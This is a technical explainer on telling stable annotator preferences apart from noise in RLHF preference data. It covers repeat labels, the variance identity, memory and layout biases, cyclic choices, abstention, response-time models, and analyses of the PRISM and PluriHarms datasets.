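The most useful further data is a second label from the same person on the same pair. If labels differ only because of noise, an annotator will contradict herself as often as she contradicts a colleague. If they differ because of stable preferences, she will usually repeat her first answer. To compare these rates, a developer has to record who gave each label.

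### Asking the same person twice

As before, a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Each annotator has a long-run average choice, m. Across annotators, m has mean μ and variance τ, which measures persistent disagreement.

Suppose an annotator labels the pair twice, and each label is a fresh draw from her own tendencies. The product of her two labels is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and its expected value is m × m. Averaged over all annotators, this is the mean of m², which equals τ + μ² by the definition of variance. If the two labels come from different people chosen at random, the expected product is only μ × μ. Subtracting gives

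(τ + μ²) − μ² = τ

So persistent disagreement is the covariance of two labels by the same person. Saravanan and colleagues prove this and restate it in terms of disagreement rates, which are easier to picture. If the product averages P, the labels differ in a fraction (1 − P)/2 of cases. Therefore

- two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2
- one person disagrees with herself with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2

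The difference between these rates is τ/2.

If a pair splits 50/50, two random annotators disagree half the time. If annotators reverse themselves 10% of the time, the difference between these rates is 0.4 and τ is 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The table gives other cases.

| Pooled split | Two people disagree | One person reverses herself | τ | Share of disagreement that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
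| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 10% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 84/16 | 27% | 10% | 0.34 | 63% |
| 95/5 | 9.5% | 5% | 0.09 | 47% |

A reversal rate therefore means little unless we also know how the pool splits. If the pool divides 95/5, about half of the disagreement is noise even when people reverse themselves on only 5% of comparisons.

Repeat labels also leave open how persistence varies across annotators. When τ is 0.8 on an even split, every annotator might pick her preferred answer about 95% of the time, or 80% of annotators might always give the same answer while the other 20% choose at random. In both cases, two labels from the same annotator differ 10% of the time. A third label wouldn't distinguish the cases, because 85% of annotators would give three matching labels in either one. With four labels, 80.5% and 82.5% of annotators, respectively,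 would match on all four, so a developer would need a lot of data to see the difference.

Estimating τ takes less data. If 100 annotators each label an evenly split pair twice and 10% of them reverse their choice, the standard error of τ is about 0.06. A developer who only wants the average τ over a dataset can collect just three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons, two from one person and one from someone else, then compare how often people disagree with themselves and with each other. If the comparisons resemble the 50/50 example, the standard error of the average τ is about 0.04.

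Formal guarantees require much more data. Saravanan and colleagues prove a general bound on how much is needed to guarantee the right decision on a single comparison with 95% confidence. For the simulated choice described earlier, between correcting labels, personalizing answers and asking further questions, the bound requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 anonymous labels. In the simulation itself, at most 64 repeats and 64 labels with an option to abstain were enough, alongside the anonymous labels. Repeats alone identified the cases that called for personalization but missed those where annotators had no preference.

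### Memory, changing tastes and screen position

The identity assumes that an annotator's second label depends on her tendencies but not on her first label. If she remembers her first answer and copies it, she looks more consistent than she is. Suppose nobody has a preference, but on half of the repeats people remember their earlier choice and make it again. They reverse themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%, so the estimate of τ is 0.5 when the true value is zero. In general, if annotators copy a fraction c of their labels, the estimate rises by 2c times the true reversal rate, so the error is largest where people are least consistent.

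Changing tastes bias the estimate downwards because it measures only the disagreement that lasts from one session to the next. Suppose the annotators form two equal camps and never make mistakes, but 20% of them switch camps before the second session. The estimate is 0.6, although the camps disagree completely in both sessions.

Repeating pairs after delays of different lengths can help. But reversals should become more common both as people forget their first answers and as their tastes change, so a rising reversal rate doesn't show which is happening. A rate that levels off after a few days would suggest that people have forgotten their first answers and that their tastes are steady.

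McCausland and colleagues addressed both problems in their experiment with 141 people. They mixed 40 unrelated choices in with the 156 they wanted to analyse, to make earlier questions harder to recognise. They also looked for participants who chose one option several times in a row and then switched to the other for good. Twelve people had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about seven. One of them switched exactly once on each of the ten pairs (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸), which suggests that this person changed their mind or strategy partway through.

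The screen layout can produce false persistence too. Suppose every annotator picks whichever answer is on the left. If the developer shuffles the layout between annotators but shows each annotator the same layout both times, nobody changes their choice, while different annotators disagree half the time. The estimate of τ is then 1, even though nobody prefers either answer. Shuffling again before the second label brings the estimate down to zero.

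### Linking labels on different comparisons

Even if no annotator labeled the same pair twice, a developer may know that two labels came from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and co-authors use such linked labels to estimate how much rewards vary between people, which anonymous labels can't show.

Their method trains a model on pairs of labels, usually from different comparisons, to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. The analyst then applies the model to a comparison paired with itself. If an annotator chooses A over B with probability p, the model's output for "A both times" estimates the average of p² across annotators. Its output for "A, then B" estimates the average of p(1 − p). Adding the two gives the average of p, so the analyst can calculate

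variance of p = average of p² − (average of p)²

This variance is τ/4, because m = 2p − 1. To convert it into a variance of rewards, the analyst divides it by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average reward difference. The slope is 1/4 when that difference is zero.

The conversion works best when preferences are weak. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by one point and half prefer B by one point. Then p is 73% or 27%, and the estimated variance of the reward difference is 0.85, close to the true value of 1. If the preferences are three points instead, the estimate is 3.3, well below the true value of 9, because the curve flattens and extra strength hardly changes anyone's choices. The method also needs the trained model to be accurate about repeated comparisons, which the dataset may not contain.

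Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three equally common types of user, standard DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the responses with the highest average reward lay on either side. The corrected version favoured those on the sides.

They also consider a dataset in which someone of every type labels every comparison. The cases where everyone agrees are then enough to estimate the average difference in utility between two options, A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that all the types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds. The log of these odds is therefore the sum of the types' utility differences, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

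Suppose there are three equally common types of annotator. Two prefer A by two points, and the third prefers B by five. A gets 59% of the pooled labels, but B has the higher average utility. When all three types give the same label, they correctly favor B 73% of the time, but they agree on only about 2% of occasions. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and converges on the highest average utility must ignore the labels on which types disagree. To use those labels, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

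### Catching people who choose in a circle

If one person compares A with B, B with C and C with A, her three labels together show whether her choices form a cycle, which no ranking allows. In the earlier example, half the annotators cycle in one direction and half in the other, so every pooled share is 50%. Linking each label to its annotator would show that all of them cycle.

Occasional circles can come from slips. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking and mislabels each pair with probability e. Her choices among three items form a circle with probability e(1 − e), and she reverses herself on a repeated pair with probability 2e(1 − e). So if slips cause all the circles and reversals, and all three pairs are equally difficult, circles should be half as common as reversals. A 10% error rate gives 9% circles and 18% reversals, and choosing at random gives 25% and 50%.

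A much higher rate of circles needs another explanation. Annotators could be judging different pairs by different criteria, or one pair could be hard to judge. If an annotator is certain about A over B and B over C but guesses between A and C, half of her triples form a circle. The reversal rates for each pair would reveal this, because she would reverse herself only between A and C.

Someone whose choices form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, isn't following a fixed ranking, but she may still fit a random utility model. If she draws one of Condorcet's three rankings at random for each choice, her choices across the three pairs will form a circle a third of the time, and her choice probabilities will still satisfy every condition for random utility. To test this, an analyst needs enough repeats of each choice to estimate those probabilities.

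### A random utility test for each person

McCausland and colleagues collected such data in their lottery experiment, where each person saw every menu six times. The lotteries came from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who designed them to produce circular choices. He expected people to compare lotteries with similar chances of winning by prize size, and lotteries with very different chances by average payoff. The 141 participants were mostly paying attention. Twenty of the unrelated choices included a lottery that was clearly the best or clearly the worst available, or one of each, and 100 people made no mistakes on these.

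The researchers tested each person separately and measured the evidence with Bayes factors, where values above 1 favour random utility.

| Bayes factor for random utility | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2.7 to 3.5 | 22 |
| 1 to 2.7 | 93 |
| 0.37 to 1 | 17 |
| 0.05 to 0.37 | 5 |
| Below 0.02 | 4 |

The highest possible value was about 17, so nobody came close to a decisive pass. The evidence is stronger when combined across people. A model in which most participants satisfy random utility predicts the data far better than one that restricts nobody, and the share who satisfy it is most plausibly between 80% and 96%.

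The four clear failures would be easy to miss in pooled choices. But a pass for one person is limited evidence because, as McCausland and colleagues point out, someone who follows one random utility model and then switches to another is hard to distinguish from someone who follows a mixture of the two throughout.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how consistent individuals are. Most participants tended to favour one lottery heavily when they chose repeatedly from the same menu, whereas the pooled shares in the Canadian experiment were moderate.

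Developers could hardly repeat this design for chatbot answers. Each participant made 156 choices involving five simple lotteries, typically in about 13 minutes, because a lottery takes only seconds to read. Even with that many choices, the strongest evidence for random utility in any one person was about 3.5 to 1.

### Rankings of three or more answers

A ranking shows which of a person's preferences go together. In Fishburn's example, two populations with no ranking in common choose each answer equally often from every menu, but a single ranking of the four answers from each person would tell them apart. Similarly, if one camp ranks three answers A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, only those two rankings would appear, while people who toss coins would produce all six.

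In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) cite earlier work and state that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the mix of preferences among annotators. This applies when the developer can't tell which pairwise labels came from the same annotator. If she knows that one annotator labelled all three pairs among A, B and C, those labels already give that annotator's ranking, unless they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

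One ranking per person still can't separate differences in taste from noise. The 105 consistent annotators described earlier would produce the same collection of rankings as people who share a utility and draw new noise each time they rank. To distinguish the two groups, the developer would have to ask each person to rank the same answers again. Ranking also hides cyclic preferences, because annotators have to put the answers in order even if their choices on separate pairs would have formed a cycle.

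### An option to abstain

If annotators can abstain, the abstention rate measures α, the share of occasions on which they have no strict preference. μ is A's share of all responses, including abstentions, minus B's share. Undecided annotators who favour the left-hand answer no longer distort this difference.

In the 50/50 pair with 10% reversals, τ is 0.8. If the developer adds a "no preference" button and 40% of annotators choose A, 40% choose B and 20% abstain, then α is 0.2 and τ can be at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which equals the estimate from the repeats. τ reaches this limit only if 80% of annotators never waver and the other 20% never have a preference. The reversals must therefore come from the annotators with no preference, which three labels per person could not show. If nobody had abstained, the reversals would have to come from slips or changing preferences.

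This assumes that people abstain exactly when they have no preference, but some may abstain to save effort, and others may guess even though they could abstain. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other surveys, adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

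A single button also lumps together ties, refusals and answers that the annotator finds impossible to compare. Saravanan and colleagues show that the developer needs a separate button to measure each one.

### Response times

Response times can show how strongly people feel, even if the labels are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches either an upper boundary, b, where she chooses A, or a lower boundary, −b, where she chooses B. The total drifts towards the answer she prefers at a rate equal to her utility difference, v, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Her choices, considered without their times, follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a score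 difference of 2bv.

In the earlier example, 60 annotators prefer A by one point and 40 prefer B by five. If b is 1/2, their choices still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and those with the weaker preference take 2.3 times as long on average. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. Multiplying the weight by +1 for A or −1 for B gives a number whose expected value is the annotator's utility difference. Averaging these numbers over all labels then estimates the population's average utility difference, with only one label per person. The researchers prove that this works even if the analyst doesn't know b and has to estimate it from the response times.

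The proof assumes that all annotators have the same b, meaning they are equally cautious. If some are more cautious, their slow choices can look like weak preferences. Reading time is also a problem, because a basic drift-diffusion model treats the whole response time as deciding time, but an annotator may spend most of a minute reading two long answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

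The method was tested on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay. Each method's estimate of the average preference was compared with the average of separate estimates for each person, and a score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. With 5,000 choices, the method scored about 0.998, while a Bradley–Terry model without response times levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement was consistent, but the Bradley–Terry score was already close to 1. The participants did not compare chatbot answers, and standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

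Response times also don't measure persistent disagreement. If each annotator's strength of preference changes from day to day, the anonymous labels and times can look the same as if each person had a fixed preference. The method estimates the average preference, but not whether each person's preference is stable over time.

### What datasets with annotator identities show

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations with language models and ratings of their answers from 1,500 participants, each with a stable identifier. In PluriHarms, released in 2026, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts are, and many of them rated the same items. Both use scales of up to 100 points, so their reversal rates are not directly comparable with those for pairwise choices.

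Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for cases where one person rated two very similar items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar items rated by the same person | 683 pairs | 673 pairs |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The two PRISM rates can both be right only if annotators with many similar items were much more consistent than the rest. The PluriHarms rate is also hard to interpret, because some of the prompts counted as similar differed in how harmful they were. When the researchers judged two prompts equivalent, 71% of the rating pairs were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

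Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured persistent differences in how annotators use the rating scale. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj started with a reward model that predicts the same rating for every annotator, then adjusted its level and spread for each one, pulling the adjustments towards the average when the annotator had given few ratings. The typical error on new ratings from the same people fell by 8.6% on PRISM and 9.7% on PluriHarms. These stable habits account for roughly a sixth of the shared model's squared error.

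But these habits aren't disagreement about which answer is better, because stretching or shifting one person's scores leaves their order unchanged. The reward model's accuracy on pairwise comparisons was 68.3% with or without the adjustment. This source of persistent difference would disappear in pairwise labels. The remaining five-sixths contains noise and any stable preferences about particular answers, and Raj's adjustment doesn't separate them.

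Demographic information is a poor substitute for annotator identities. Raj compared the adjustments with six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. Only gender had a statistically clear relationship with them, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people's ratings were.

Most preference datasets can't show what share of disagreement persists, even when they include annotator identities. Ghafouri and colleagues note that these datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person. Without repeats, a developer can calculate how often two annotators disagree but not how much of that disagreement comes from each annotator's own inconsistency.

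### Labelling errors or missing preferences?

One view is that annotators mostly have real preferences and label inconsistently because they skim, misread the question or click the wrong button. If so, clearer instructions and better screening would remove much of the inconsistency, and a model with a separate error rate for each annotator could handle the rest. On this view, a developer should treat a reversal as a measurement error and try to recover the answer the annotator meant to give.

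Ghafouri and colleagues argue that there is often no such answer. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers on some issues. People can answer a question without having an opinion on it. Others weigh real considerations but form their judgment on the spot, so it depends on whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on labels from this second group can be reasonable. Someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a random utility model describes well. They object that the same model also fits labels from people with no preference.

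To see how common each case is, they examined 44 occasions on which a PRISM participant gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 57% of the 44 cases to the absence of any preference, 32% to judgments formed on the spot and 9% to measurement flaws such as careless reading.

These percentages cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't measure how often annotators lack preferences in general. The classification also depended heavily on the content being rated. The researchers assumed that people have no preferences about routine greetings, so they classified inconsistent ratings of greetings as missing preferences. But an annotator who was bored and moved the slider at random would produce the same ratings.

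Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as the explanation because inconsistency remains among annotators who pass attention checks, and it varies with wording and content. In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Random slips that cancel out wouldn't do this. However, people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

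A developer could test the two views by asking annotators to redo the comparisons on which they reversed themselves, with more time and an option to abstain. Annotators who had made a mistake should settle on one answer and give it again on later repeats, while those with no preference should abstain or keep reversing themselves about as often as before.
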